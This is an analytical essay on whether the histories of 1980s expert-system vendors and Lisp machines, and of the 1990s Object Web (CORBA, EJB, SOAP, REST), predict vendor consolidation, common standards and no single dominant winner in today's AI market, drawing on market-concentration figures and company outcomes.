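# Do past technology booms predict how AI tools will consolidate and standardise?

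## The forecast and how to test it

The market for artificial intelligence (AI) has expanded very fast since 2022, and nobody knows which of its companies and products will last. One way to guess is to look at what became of earlier technology booms. James Cusick, a software engineer at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, did this with the Object Web, a boom of the 1990s, in *An Object Web Seminar* (March 2026). He suggested that, "if the history of the Object Web is any guide", today's AI tools may be around for a long time, but with "vendor consolidation, technical standardization, and less of a winner take all scenario".

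The Object Web was the 1990s plan to build web applications from software objects (self-contained pieces of program, each with its own data and a fixed set of operations) that call one another across networks. Cusick came across the introduction to a 1999 AT&T seminar on the subject. By the time he found it, most of its ideas had survived under other names, and most of the vendors had become part of larger companies. Extending this pattern to AI takes only the modest assumption that in any boom some products win, others fade, and the useful parts become part of ordinary software.

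AI has had booms of its own. Researchers founded the field in the 1950s, but by the mid-1970s their early programs had disappointed the governments that funded them, and the funding was cut. This was the first "AI winter", a period in which funding for and interest in AI fall sharply. Investment returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which reason with hand-written rules taken from human specialists, and then a second winter followed. The boom of the late 1990s was in web businesses, or "dot-com" companies, and it ended when share prices crashed in 2000. AI's current boom began in 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on examples. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design that made training on text much easier, as *How the AI Supply Chain Evolved From Transistors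 to Frontier Models* recounts. That design led to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer questions, and which reached the general public when ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

As Cusick words it, the forecast could hardly be wrong. Cusick hedges it with "perhaps" and "might be fair to say", and doesn't give a deadline, a measure or a particular part of the AI market. The prediction that today's tools will last is the loosest part, because Cusick counts a technology as surviving if it continues under another label and a company as surviving if someone else now owns it, so almost anything would qualify. The other three parts (fewer vendors, common standards, no single dominant winner) are more useful because each can be made specific enough to turn out false.

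### Five layers of the market

Anyone testing the forecast has to specify which part of AI the test covers. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues searched more than 13,000 public documents and extracted a network of about 9,700 organisations that supply, fund, own or compete with one another. Dividing the supply chain into five layers is enough for the forecast. Most of the example firms in the table come from that paper. The last column draws on *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

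| Layer | What suppliers sell | Features that can favour large or early suppliers, according to the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors and memory, and the machines that make them (Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, ASML) | High fixed costs, long development times, high switching costs |
| Cloud | Rented computing power (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud) | Heavy capital spending, economies of scale, customer inertia |
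| Models | Large trained models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral) | High fixed costs, data from users that improves the product, reputation |
| Tools and agents | Software that connects models to data and other programs, or lets them carry out long tasks | No separate entry |
| Applications | Finished products for businesses and consumers, such as chatbots | Network effects, switching costs, default placement |

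One company often operates in several layers. OpenAI does research, sells access to its models and runs a chatbot, and some cloud companies train their own models. A purchase can therefore cross layers. If a cloud company that sells no AI tools buys an independent toolmaker, the tools layer loses an independent supplier, but the purchase doesn't change any supplier's share of tool sales.

Cusick does not specify which "AI tools" the forecast covers. The Object Web's vendors sold software for building and running other software, so the tools-and-agents layer is the closest match. Models come next, since the worry about a single winner is mostly about them. The analogy is weakest for chips and cloud, where suppliers need factories and data centres.

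### Fewer vendors

Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent suppliers through mergers, acquisitions and closures. Economists who study young industries use the term "shakeout" for a period in which many firms leave an industry while its output keeps growing. The two overlap because other firms in the same industry often buy the ones that leave (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006, *Creative Destruction in Industries*). But suppliers can also disappear because customers have stopped buying, which would be consolidation without a shakeout. Cusick, who expects the tools to stay in use, must mean something closer to a shakeout.

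If nearly every new industry goes through a shakeout, forecasting one for AI is not a bold claim. Jovanovic and Tse write that most industries do go through one, based on records of individual products such as television sets, penicillin and zippers. *Industry Shakeouts after an Innovation Breakthrough* (2024), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, disputes this. It looked for breakthroughs across the whole American economy by finding long-lasting surges in the entry of new firms, and concluded that shakeouts afterwards were "the exception, not the rule". It attributes this to recent breakthroughs coming mostly in industries where size brings little advantage and newcomers catch up quickly. That description does not fit the makers of large models, who face high fixed costs and economies of scale, but it may well fit the makers of tools. The consolidation forecast could therefore be wrong,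 and is more likely to be wrong for tools than for models.

The OECD's count of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding provides a baseline. It rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The claim fails for models if the count has not fallen well below its peak by the deadline. Mergers alone are not enough evidence, because the number of suppliers still grows if twenty firms are taken over in a year when thirty new ones enter the market.

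Cusick sets no deadline for the forecast. Ten years seems fair, because larger companies took about that long after the 1999 seminar to acquire the Object Web's vendors. On that timescale, the events of 2026 can show only which way a layer is moving.

### Common standards

Standardisation is convergence on shared interfaces or formats, such as the thread on a bolt or the rules by which computers exchange data on the internet. Some standards are formal, meaning that a standards body deliberates on and publishes them. Others are de facto, meaning that so many people have adopted one design that it has become the norm. Belleflamme (2000), in *Coordination on Formal vs. de facto Standards*, describes formal standards as higher in quality and more legitimate than de facto ones, but slower to develop.

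*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways that rival products come to work together. Suppliers can compete until one design prevails, as the makers of Blu-ray and HD-DVD discs did. They can negotiate in a standards body. A powerful company, customer or government can impose a design on everyone else. Or everyone can forgo agreement and use converters, which translate between systems that remain different. The first three routes lead to a common standard, so Cusick's claim would be true if AI took any of them. The claim would be false if AI took the converter route, even if customers hardly noticed the lack of a standard.

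The claim is best tested in the tools-and-agents layer, where a model reaches outside data and programs. It holds if most leading suppliers support the same interface, so that a developer can write a connection once and use it with any of them. It fails if they keep incompatible interfaces and developers have to write each connection several times or have it translated. Publishing a specification is not enough. CORBA, a formal standard of 1991, let programs in different languages and on different machines call one another's objects. It was central to the Object Web, but Cusick names it as the main thing on the seminar's programme that found little lasting use.

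### No single dominant winner

In a winner-take-all market, a single supplier ends up with most of the sales or profit. Cusick predicts "less of" this but does not say less than what. It could mean less than today or less than investors expect. An absolute test avoids this ambiguity. The claim fails at a given layer if one supplier takes more than half of the sales or profit and keeps that position for several years. Each layer needs a separate answer because the chip layer could have a dominant firm while the application layer has none.

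Economists largely agree on what pushes a market towards one winner, and *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) summarises the account. A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is direct for telephones, because more users means more people to call, and indirect for computers, because more users attract more software. Buyers join the network they expect to win, which helps it to win, and the market "tips". Switching costs then keep those buyers where they are. These are whatever a customer must spend or lose to change supplier, as when moving a bank account or learning new software.

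Switching costs do not always help the leader grow, though. Klemperer also describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which a firm with many captive customers earns more by charging them high prices than by cutting prices to win new ones. Smaller rivals can then undercut it, so large market shares tend to shrink.

Multihoming, the use of several competing suppliers at the same time, works against tipping too. Most shops accept several payment cards, so no card company can shut the others out. Farrell and Simcoe cite researchers who argued that the video game console market had become less concentrated because more and more developers released their games on several consoles.

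The claim about winners is tied to the claim about standards because customers can leave the leader without losing the network if products are compatible, which makes a large existing customer base worth less to its owner. Klemperer notes that large firms may prefer incompatibility for this reason. But common standards do not always weaken the leaders. The OECD warns that they, along with open-source software (software whose code anyone may use and change), can also build up an ecosystem that mainly benefits a few early companies.

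### Counting firms and measuring dominance

It may look as if fewer vendors must mean more dominance, in which case Cusick's forecast would contradict itself. A little arithmetic shows that it doesn't. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When market shares are in per cent, the index runs from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives large firms far more weight than small ones. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the rules American authorities use to judge mergers, classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

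Suppose a market has eleven firms, one with 80% of sales and ten with 2% each. The index is 80² + 10 × 2² = 6,440. Some years later only three firms remain, each with a third of sales, and the index is 3 × 33.3², or about 3,333. The market has eight fewer suppliers, and none is dominant. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, which is about 1.6 for the original market and three for the later one. So the claims that there will be fewer vendors and no dominant winner can both be true.

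The vendor claim can also come true while the claim about winners fails badly. If the leader in the original market buys five of its small rivals, six firms remain, one of them with 90%, and the index rises from 6,440 to 8,120. If the ten small firms merge with one another instead, the index still rises, to 6,800, although the leader has gained no share and now faces one rival with 20% rather than ten with 2% each.

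The HHI alone is a poor test of either claim. The three equal firms are far above the American threshold for high concentration, yet none of them dominates. Testing for fewer vendors requires a count of independent suppliers, and testing for a single winner requires the leading firm's share. The index is most useful as a quick check for a majority holder. Any firm with more than half the market contributes more than 2,500 points by itself, so an accurate HHI below 2,500 rules one out.

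Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed or collected the index for several layers as of July 2026. Cloud scored 1,410. Among the steps in making AI chips, high-bandwidth memory scored 4,174 and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one component, scored 8,100. For the AI processors themselves, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, about 86%, which alone puts the index above 7,390. By the test proposed above, this part of the chip layer already has a dominant firm, so the claim could come true there only if that firm's share fell a long way.

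Models came out lowest, at about 1,150, with no supplier above 19%. That figure measures usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. It probably makes the market look more evenly divided than it is, because people who use such a service are the most likely to multihome. Akimitsu also reports an index of around 490 for 2025, based on how many leading models each developer produced, and one of about 5,539 for the first seven months of 2026, based on which country the developers came from. All of these figures describe the model layer, and none measures sales or profit, which the definition of winner-take-all requires. The OECD says in its brief on the same market that data on market shares is difficult to obtain.

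## Expert systems and Lisp machines in the 1980s

The first large market for AI tools formed in the 1980s around expert systems. Companies sold software for building other software, much as the Object Web's vendors did a decade later, and some sold special computers to run it. Nearly all of these companies have since closed, changed business or joined larger companies, so the outcome is clear enough to compare with each part of Cusick's forecast.

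### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. One is the set of hand-written rules, each of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The other is an inference engine, the program that applies the rules to a particular case. Three rules are enough to advise the owner of a car that won't start:

1. If the headlights are dim, the battery is weak.
2. If the battery is weak and more than five years old, replace it.
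3. If the battery is weak and no more than five years old, recharge it.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. Suppose the headlights are dim and the battery is six years old. These facts satisfy rule 1, so the engine adds the fact that the battery is weak. That fact and the battery's age satisfy rule 2, so the engine recommends a replacement. It then stops because nothing further follows from the rules.

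Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion. To check whether the battery needs replacing, the engine finds rule 2, which ends in that advice. Rule 2 requires a weak battery, which rule 1 can establish if the headlights are dim. No rule concludes anything about headlights, so the program asks the user about them, and then about the battery's age. This method suits diagnosis, where each answer determines what is worth asking next. When most of the data is available at the start, forward chaining is a better fit.

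The engine contains nothing about cars, so a company can remove the rules and sell what is left, known as a "shell". Researchers at Stanford University had removed the rules from MYCIN, a system that advised doctors on antibiotics. The resulting shell, EMYCIN, became the basis of the company Teknowledge.

### A system that paid for itself

The boom's most persuasive example of a successful expert system came from Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker. Its customers chose from a wide range of components, and some orders left out essential parts or combined parts that didn't work together. Technical editors corrected these orders by hand, which held up production. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote an expert system, first called R1 and later XCON, to do this work. It went into service in 1981 and came to configure almost every Digital computer, saving the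 company $25 million a year, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*.

XCON also took a lot of work to maintain. Polit, writing from inside Digital in *R1 And Beyond*, reported that the system arrived in 1980 with about 750 rules, and that the company's engineers needed a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. By the time Polit wrote, it had 2,500 rules, and he thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, and Digital was designing a new rule language to make the changes easier.

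New rules could also interfere with old ones. A reader who had helped to bring XCON into Digital recalled, in a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, that the program would go into an endless loop after an update and that finding the cause took hours. The programmers eventually made the rules run in a fixed order, which defeated much of the purpose of using an engine that selects which rule to run next.

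XCON was a worthwhile investment despite its maintenance burden. A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen*, a blog post and not a strong source, puts the maintenance staff at 59. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost less than $6 million a year, against savings of $25 million. But Digital had an expensive, repetitive problem and long-standing ties with university AI laboratories, and few other buyers had both.

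### Shells and machines for sale

Expert systems still attracted money quickly. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the expert systems boom with the present one, reports typical estimates of about $1 billion of investment in 1985 alone. Large companies such as IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use. Sales were much smaller than this investment. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the period's start-ups, puts the expert systems market at $74 million in 1985.

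Teknowledge, Inference, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp led the sale of shells. IntelliCorp's main product, KEE, cost about $60,000, and Teknowledge's cheaper M.1 cost about $12,000. Most of the early shells were written in Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Lisp programs needed a lot of memory and ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two companies with roots in MIT's AI laboratory, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), therefore sold computers designed to run Lisp. Texas Instruments and Xerox, both far larger, also entered this market.

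Forecasters overestimated the AI market. Phillips found that 1986 predictions for the whole market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, while actual revenue was about $400 million. INPUT (1985), a market research firm, was more cautious. It was certain that people would first overrate expert systems and then undervalue them, but couldn't tell how far along this cycle the market was.

### Why the businesses failed

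A shell spared its buyer only the easier part of building an expert system. Senator points out that most of the cost lay in acquiring specialists' knowledge and putting it into a usable form. Customers therefore wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their own line of business, but vendors were selling empty shells. Few corporate computing departments could fill a shell without help, so the vendors became consultancies. According to Phillips, services made up half of Teknowledge's sales in the last six months of 1985, and software only a quarter. Consulting income grows only as fast as a firm can hire, and investors in a software company had hoped for faster growth.

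This can't be the whole explanation, because companies that sold the knowledge failed too. Palladian loaded its programs with the expertise of MIT business professors and charged $95,000 for one that evaluated investment plans. The company raised more than $20 million and closed in 1989. Applied Expert Systems sold a program for financial planners and lost most of its revenue when its main client, the insurer Travelers, dropped out after a change in tax law. Both companies wrote their products in Lisp for special hardware, and prospective customers did not want to maintain another kind of computer.

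Aion, a newer company, instead sold a shell that ran on the IBM mainframes many large companies already had. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter's annual review, named it the leading seller of both mainframe and mid-priced tools in 1989. Compatibility with customers' existing computers seems to have mattered at least as much as built-in knowledge.

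The Lisp machines lost to cheaper computers. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers, so they had more money to spend on improving them. A company called Lucid then sold a version of Lisp that ran on these workstations. Tom Knight, who helped design the original Lisp machine, told Phillips that a Symbolics computer was still much better than a workstation but cost about twice as much. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, but this did not save the company. Symbolics had also signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. In the late 1980s DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut funding that many of the field's customers depended on.

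### What became of the vendors

The table follows Senator for the four shell companies, with details from Phillips, and Phillips for the rest.

| Company | Main product | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | Shells | Merged with American Cimflex around the end of 1988; ceased to operate between 2007 and 2010 |
| Inference | Shell (ART) | Moved into software for call centres; a buyer acquired it in 1999 |
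| Carnegie Group | Lisp-based tools | Became mainly a consultancy; the British firm Logica bought it for $35 million in 1998 |
| IntelliCorp | Shell (KEE) | Moved into other business software; sold its assets to Tricentis in 2019 |
| Aion and AICorp | Mainframe shells | Merged as Trinzic in 1992; Trinzic joined Platinum Technology in 1995 |
| LMI | Lisp machines | Filed for bankruptcy in 1987 |
| Symbolics | Lisp machines | Filed for bankruptcy in January 1993; Symbolics Technology bought its assets |
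| Texas Instruments | Lisp machines | Discontinued them in 1991 |
| Xerox | Lisp machines | Moved the business into a new company in 1988 and shut that company in 1989 |

Teknowledge's government services business had a separate history. It went to a company called ISX, which Lockheed Martin later acquired.

The number of suppliers of both expert system shells and Lisp machines fell, which fits Cusick's forecast, but it fell in different ways. The shell market had a shakeout in the strict sense, with firms leaving while sales grew. Cutter Information Corp. reported that several vendors of expert system tools had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988, and estimated that American vendors' income from tools rose from less than $70 million in 1988 to more than $80 million in 1989. In the Lisp machine market, the customers left, and even a company as large as Texas Instruments had no reason to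 stay.

Takeovers also came late. In 1996, ten years after the height of the boom, all four leading expert-system shell companies still existed, but they now made their money mainly from consulting, call-centre software and similar products. A count of company names that year would have missed most of the consolidation, so a count of today's AI vendors needs to record what each one sells.

No single company ever dominated the market for shells. In 1989 Aion led in mainframe and mid-priced tools, IntelliCorp in tools written in Lisp, and Paperback Software in cheap programs for personal computers. The newsletter expected Aion to be the most successful vendor of 1990, with sales of just over $30 million, less than a third of the tool income it projected for the whole market.

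Lisp machines came much closer to a winner-take-all market. In 1986 Symbolics had 58% of sales, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%, which gives an HHI of about 3,800. Symbolics was above the 50% threshold for a dominant firm, though one year's figure doesn't show how long it stayed there. Its lead mattered little once buyers could run Lisp on a Sun workstation. Symbolics' share of all computers bought to run AI programs would have been far smaller, and a better indicator of how vulnerable it was.

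### The second AI winter

Some researchers saw the downturn coming. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years the start-ups had all failed and everyone had renamed their research projects. The Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987, and in 1988 the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI, according to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*. Attendance at AAAI's annual conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

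People inside the market found it hard to tell when the decline had ended. Cutter Information Corp., a newsletter publisher, had good information on sales and talked to both vendors and customers, but it mistook a pause in the decline for the end. Early in 1990 it declared that "the AI winter is over" and that the vendors with successful products could look forward to some prosperous years. It thought Aion and AICorp were in the best position. Two years later the two companies merged, and three years after that they were part of a company that sold data-warehousing software.

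Many of the systems customers had built also went out of use. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced by telephone a group of commercial systems from a 1987 catalogue. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Most of the losses had causes other than technical or economic failure, mainly users who never accepted the system, developers who left, trouble moving from development to maintenance, and changes in the company's priorities.

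Senator puts more weight on technical faults. Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edge of their subject, could not learn, and cost a lot to maintain. The two accounts overlap, because a system whose rules need constant revision becomes hard to maintain as soon as the people who understand the rules leave. Gill's finding does rule out the simplest explanation, that the technology never worked, because it shows that a tool can do its job and pay for itself yet still be out of use within five years.

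### Standards that came late

The boom did produce one common standard, for the Lisp language itself. Laboratories had been using several incompatible dialects. In the early 1980s a group of researchers and companies agreed on a shared version, Common Lisp, and published a description of it in 1984. Vendors adopted it widely, and it became a formal American standard in 1994, the year after Symbolics went bankrupt. Common Lisp probably hurt the Lisp machine makers, since it made programs easier to move to cheaper computers. One would expect this effect from Klemperer's account of compatibility.

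The shells had no such common language. Each vendor had its own way of writing rules, and even Teknowledge's own two products were incompatible, so a customer who outgrew M.1 and bought the more powerful S.1 had to rewrite the whole system. Cutter Information Corp. reported that companies began to "standardize" in 1989, by which it meant that each company picked one vendor's tool for all its departments. This helped the chosen vendors and put others out of business, but the products remained as incompatible as before.

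In the early 1990s, researchers with money from DARPA tried to make it possible for different systems to exchange knowledge. The Knowledge Interchange Format (KIF) was a notation, based on formal logic, into which different systems could translate their facts and rules. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) standardised the messages between programs, so that one could query another or send it a fact regardless of how the other worked inside. Neither became a formal standard under its own name, but KIF influenced Common Logic, an international standard of 2007, and an industry group called FIPA published a message language similar to KQML in the late 1990s.

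Formal standards for business rules arrived later still. The World Wide Web Consortium published its Rule Interchange Format in 2010. The Object Management Group, the body behind CORBA, followed in 2015 with Decision Model and Notation, a way to diagram and write down business decisions that several rule software vendors support. By then the boom had been over for more than twenty years. The claim about standards came true within the ten-year deadline for the Lisp language but not for the shells.

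### Where the rules went

The rules lasted much better than the companies that sold them. Senator gives the example of a large airline, where different employees may each handle part of the same reservation over several days. A database coordinates their work, and an AI program separate from that database is of little use. Oracle and other database companies therefore added rule processing to their own products. A business could then store a rule, such as one that blocks orders above a customer's credit limit, alongside the data it applied to.

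IBM took a similar course. In 1989 it announced AD/Cycle, a set of software development tools with a component for building knowledge-based systems. Two decades later it bought ILOG, a French company whose rule engine became part of IBM's software for automating business decisions. Neuron Data, which had begun with an expert-system shell for the Apple Macintosh, eventually became part of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, according to Software Memories.

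A few newer companies did well by selling the same techniques inside finished products. One was i2 Technologies, whose founder came from Texas Instruments' AI laboratory. It sold software for planning factories and supply chains, and took care to make it work with its customers' other systems. Its revenue in 1998 was $362 million, nearly equal to Phillips's figure for the entire AI market in 1990. By then such firms rarely described their products as AI.

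This history gives some support to Cusick's suggestion that today's tools may be around for a long time, but only if "tools" means techniques. Someone who bought KEE in 1986 because they expected rule-based reasoning to last would have been right about the technique but still had to replace KEE.

### The comparison with language models

Senator sees large language models as another way of capturing knowledge, using text from the internet in place of hand-written rules. That knowledge is far broader, but nobody has checked it, and people can't easily inspect it because it is spread over a huge number of numerical weights. Senator expects two lessons of the 1980s to hold again: an AI technique is often most useful as one component of a larger application, and buyers should start from a business problem rather than the technology. He describes three ways a boom can end, and thinks the most likely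 is a slow deflation in which language models become an ordinary tool, which is also the outcome he hopes for.

The hardware comparison is much weaker. Both booms needed special machines, but Lisp machine makers produced small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories. Today's AI chips come from some of the world's best-funded companies, above all Nvidia, and fit into the same data centres as other computing equipment. In the 1980s, general-purpose computer manufacturers used their larger market and research budgets to catch up with the Lisp machine makers. A rival to Nvidia would now have to catch up without those advantages.

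AI is also far more widely used now. According to figures from Stanford University's AI Index that Senator cites, 78% of organisations use AI for at least one function, and corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. After adjusting for inflation, that investment is more than eighty times the rough estimate for 1985. Senator also cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. Both usage figures can be true, because an organisation can use a chatbot every day and still fail to build its own system. Together, they suggest that installing AI was still much harder than buying it.

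The makers of language models have therefore largely avoided the shell vendors' mistake, because a model comes with a great deal of general knowledge. Companies that sell software for building AI agents are more exposed. Their products still need the customer's data and procedures, and connections to the databases where the work is done. If cloud and database companies add the same functions to products customers already use, an independent toolmaker could end up like Aion.

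## The Object Web and its vendors, 1991 to 2010

By the mid-1990s, software companies were again selling tools for building other software, this time for the web. The first web pages were fixed documents. A company that wanted customers to check an order or a bill online had to connect its website to the programs that held this data, which often ran on different machines and used different programming languages. The Object Web was the idea of presenting each of these programs as an object that the website could call. Programmers call software that makes such connections "middleware". Cusick's forecast for AI rests mainly on what happened to middleware and the companies that sold it.

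### One call through CORBA

CORBA was the broadest attempt to make the Object Web work. The consortium behind it, the Object Management Group (OMG), had more than 700 members by 1997, according to Vinoski's technical introduction, *CORBA* (1997). Vinoski was an engineer at Iona, which sold CORBA products.

Suppose an online shop's website runs on Java and needs to know how many kettles are in the warehouse. A C++ program on another machine keeps the stock records. With CORBA, the exchange works as follows:

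1. The programmers describe the warehouse object in CORBA's Interface Definition Language. The line `interface Warehouse { long stock_level(in string product); };` means that the object has one operation, which takes a product's name and returns a whole number. The definition contains no instructions for finding the answer, so it doesn't tie either side to a programming language.
2. A compiler turns the definition into two pieces of code: a "stub" in Java for the website and a "skeleton" in C++ for the warehouse program.
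3. The website looks up the warehouse object in a directory and calls `stock_level("kettle")`. This looks like a call to an object inside the website's own program, but it goes to the stub.
4. The stub works with the object request broker, the CORBA software on the website's machine, to convert the call into a message. The broker sends the message across the network using a protocol called IIOP.
5. The broker on the warehouse machine receives the message and starts the stock program if it isn't already running. The skeleton converts the message into an ordinary C++ call, and the program looks up the number.
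6. The reply travels back through the skeleton, the two brokers and the stub, and the website receives it like the result of any local call.

CORBA's main attraction was that the website's programmer never had to know where the warehouse program ran or what language it used. The first version did not specify a network protocol, so different vendors' brokers could not exchange messages. Version 2.0 added one in the mid-1990s. Even then, moving a program to another vendor's broker was hard because the specification was vague about how programs should register their objects, and each vendor handled registration in its own way.

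### Alternatives from Microsoft and Sun

Microsoft promoted its own Distributed Component Object Model (DCOM) instead of supporting CORBA. DCOM did a similar job but only between Windows machines. Sun Microsystems, the company behind Java, offered Remote Method Invocation (RMI), which was simpler than CORBA because both ends of a call were Java programs and needed no language-neutral definition.

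With Sun's Enterprise JavaBeans (EJB), the programmer wrote the business rules, such as how to calculate a discount, and put them in a "container" that handled network calls, database transactions and security. The container was provided by an application server, which became the main product that the Object Web's vendors sold. EJB was part of J2EE, Sun's set of Java standards for business software. It was not strictly an alternative to CORBA, since its early versions used CORBA internally, according to BLOG@CACM's *What Ever Happened to…and Other Tech History*.

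### Why CORBA declined

Henning's *The Rise and Fall of CORBA* (2006) is the fullest account of CORBA's decline. Henning had sat on the OMG's architecture board and built CORBA products, but by 2006 was chief scientist of ZeroC, which made a competing system.

Henning first complains that CORBA was hard to use. The part that connects a program's objects to the broker took more than 200 lines of interface definitions, when about 30 would have been enough. CORBA also sent its messages unencrypted, and each service needed its own opening in the company's firewall, which conflicted with normal security policies. The OMG tried several times to fix this and gave up. Companies also couldn't upgrade an application gradually, because a new version of an interface generally meant simultaneously replacing every program that used it. A fuller text of *The Rise and Fall of CORBA* adds that commercial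 products typically cost several thousand dollars per developer, and that many vendors charged a royalty on every installed copy of the finished application.

Henning blames these faults on how the OMG wrote its standards. Members voted to request proposals, companies submitted drafts, and members voted again on which draft to adopt. They often asked the companies to merge their drafts instead of choosing one, so the standard ended up with everyone's features. Vendors wanted a standard because it made the technology easier to sell, but they also wanted to keep control of whatever set their products apart. The OMG also adopted specifications that nobody had yet implemented.

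The CORBA Component Model was the OMG's answer to EJB. Work on an earlier version began in 1996 but stalled because members disagreed, and it came to nothing. The OMG published a specification in late 1999, but some of it was impossible to implement, no commercial CORBA vendor committed to building it, and EJB was already well established.

Poor design can't fully explain CORBA's decline. EJB also proved more complicated than developers had expected, according to BLOG@CACM, but it did well for years. One of Henning's readers at ACM Queue asked how the first version of EJB, which felt "like an academic toy", could have pushed aside a technology that worked. Henning says that SOAP, CORBA's next rival, also had serious technical shortcomings. Unlike CORBA, both EJB and SOAP fitted the way companies were already building websites, and SOAP also had Microsoft's backing.

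### SOAP, then plain HTTP

Microsoft and a smaller company, DevelopMentor, created SOAP and published it in late 1999. A SOAP call does the same job as a CORBA call, but the message is a text document in XML, a format that labels each piece of data. It usually travels over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Company firewalls already let HTTP through, so they needed no new openings for SOAP. Henning thought this approach was naive about security, but it was a major reason for SOAP's success.

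The World Wide Web Consortium took over SOAP as a formal standard, and vendors added a long series of specifications for security, transactions and other matters. Developers called these "WS-*" because most of their names began with "WS-". The process reminded some developers of CORBA. *Corba and so on* (2006), a post on the software developer Tim Bray's blog, repeated the joke that "WS-* is becoming CORBA, only with angle brackets to make it slower".

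Many developers used a simpler style called REST, in which the website would send an ordinary HTTP request such as `GET /stock/kettle` and receive a short piece of text in reply. REST needs no stub, skeleton or broker. When Amazon opened its web services to outside developers, it offered both styles, and about 85% of use went to REST. The Register (2008) reported that Yahoo offered only REST, eBay offered a choice, and Google started with SOAP and later added REST. The Amazon figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests, because AWS's *REST and SOAP* describes it as an accurate but casual remark made years earlier, and the writer did not know the current number. But Barr, in *REST vs. SOAP*, another post on Amazon's blog, gives a similar split of 80% to 20%. Both figures describe outside developers using one company's services, and SOAP was probably stronger inside large organisations.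 According to BLOG@CACM, REST had replaced SOAP as the usual choice about a decade after SOAP became a standard in 2003.

Henning predicted in 2006 that web services (by which he meant SOAP and WS-*) would decline as CORBA had. This forecast from one technology's history to another's came true, at least in outline. It wasn't very daring, since developers at Amazon already preferred REST. But Henning gave a reason to expect the same outcome, which was that the new standards came from the same kind of committee, with the same conflicts of interest. Cusick gives no comparable reason why AI should follow the Object Web.

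### The AT&T seminar

Interest in CORBA peaked in about 1999, according to the University of Colorado's *Lecture 04*. More than 100 managers and engineers attended AT&T's seminar "Objects on the Web" in 1999. Speakers came from AT&T Labs, IBM and WebLogic. IBM, Sun, BEA Systems and Object Design demonstrated products, and AT&T researchers showed a tool from Yann LeCun's AI group for compressing scanned documents.

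In the keynote, William Tepfenhart of Monmouth University said that the future of objects on the web was with CORBA and that EJB would complement it. A team from WebXpress, BEA's WebLogic division, argued that companies would run their business logic on central servers and that Java was becoming the main language for networked applications. WebXpress sold products for this approach, but its prediction was a good one for business software. An AT&T developer who had worked with Python since the mid-1990s promoted a tutorial on the language, which programmers now use far more widely.

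Cusick concludes that the seminar's predictions held up well, with CORBA as the main exception. Someone who left the seminar in 1999 expecting servers, Java and Python to matter would have been right. But CORBA is a large exception, because the keynote recommended it as a standard and anyone who built a system on it would have had a niche product within a few years. Cusick was also not a detached judge, since the paper's reference list credits him with the 1999 introduction and he had written with Tepfenhart before the seminar.

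### What became of the vendors

WebLogic was no longer independent when its staff spoke at the seminar, because BEA had agreed to buy it in September 1998 for about $192 million. Tech Monitor reported that WebLogic then had 94 employees and 800 customers, and that Netscape and Sun had each recently bought an application-server company too. Consolidation had therefore begun before the boom peaked.

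Oracle bought BEA ten years later. It had offered $17 a share, BEA had asked for $21, and in January 2008 they agreed on $19.375. The total was $8.5 billion, or $7.2 billion after subtracting BEA's cash, according to MCPmag's *Oracle Acquires BEA for $7.2 Billion* (2008). Oracle announced the purchase of Sun the following year and completed it in early 2010.

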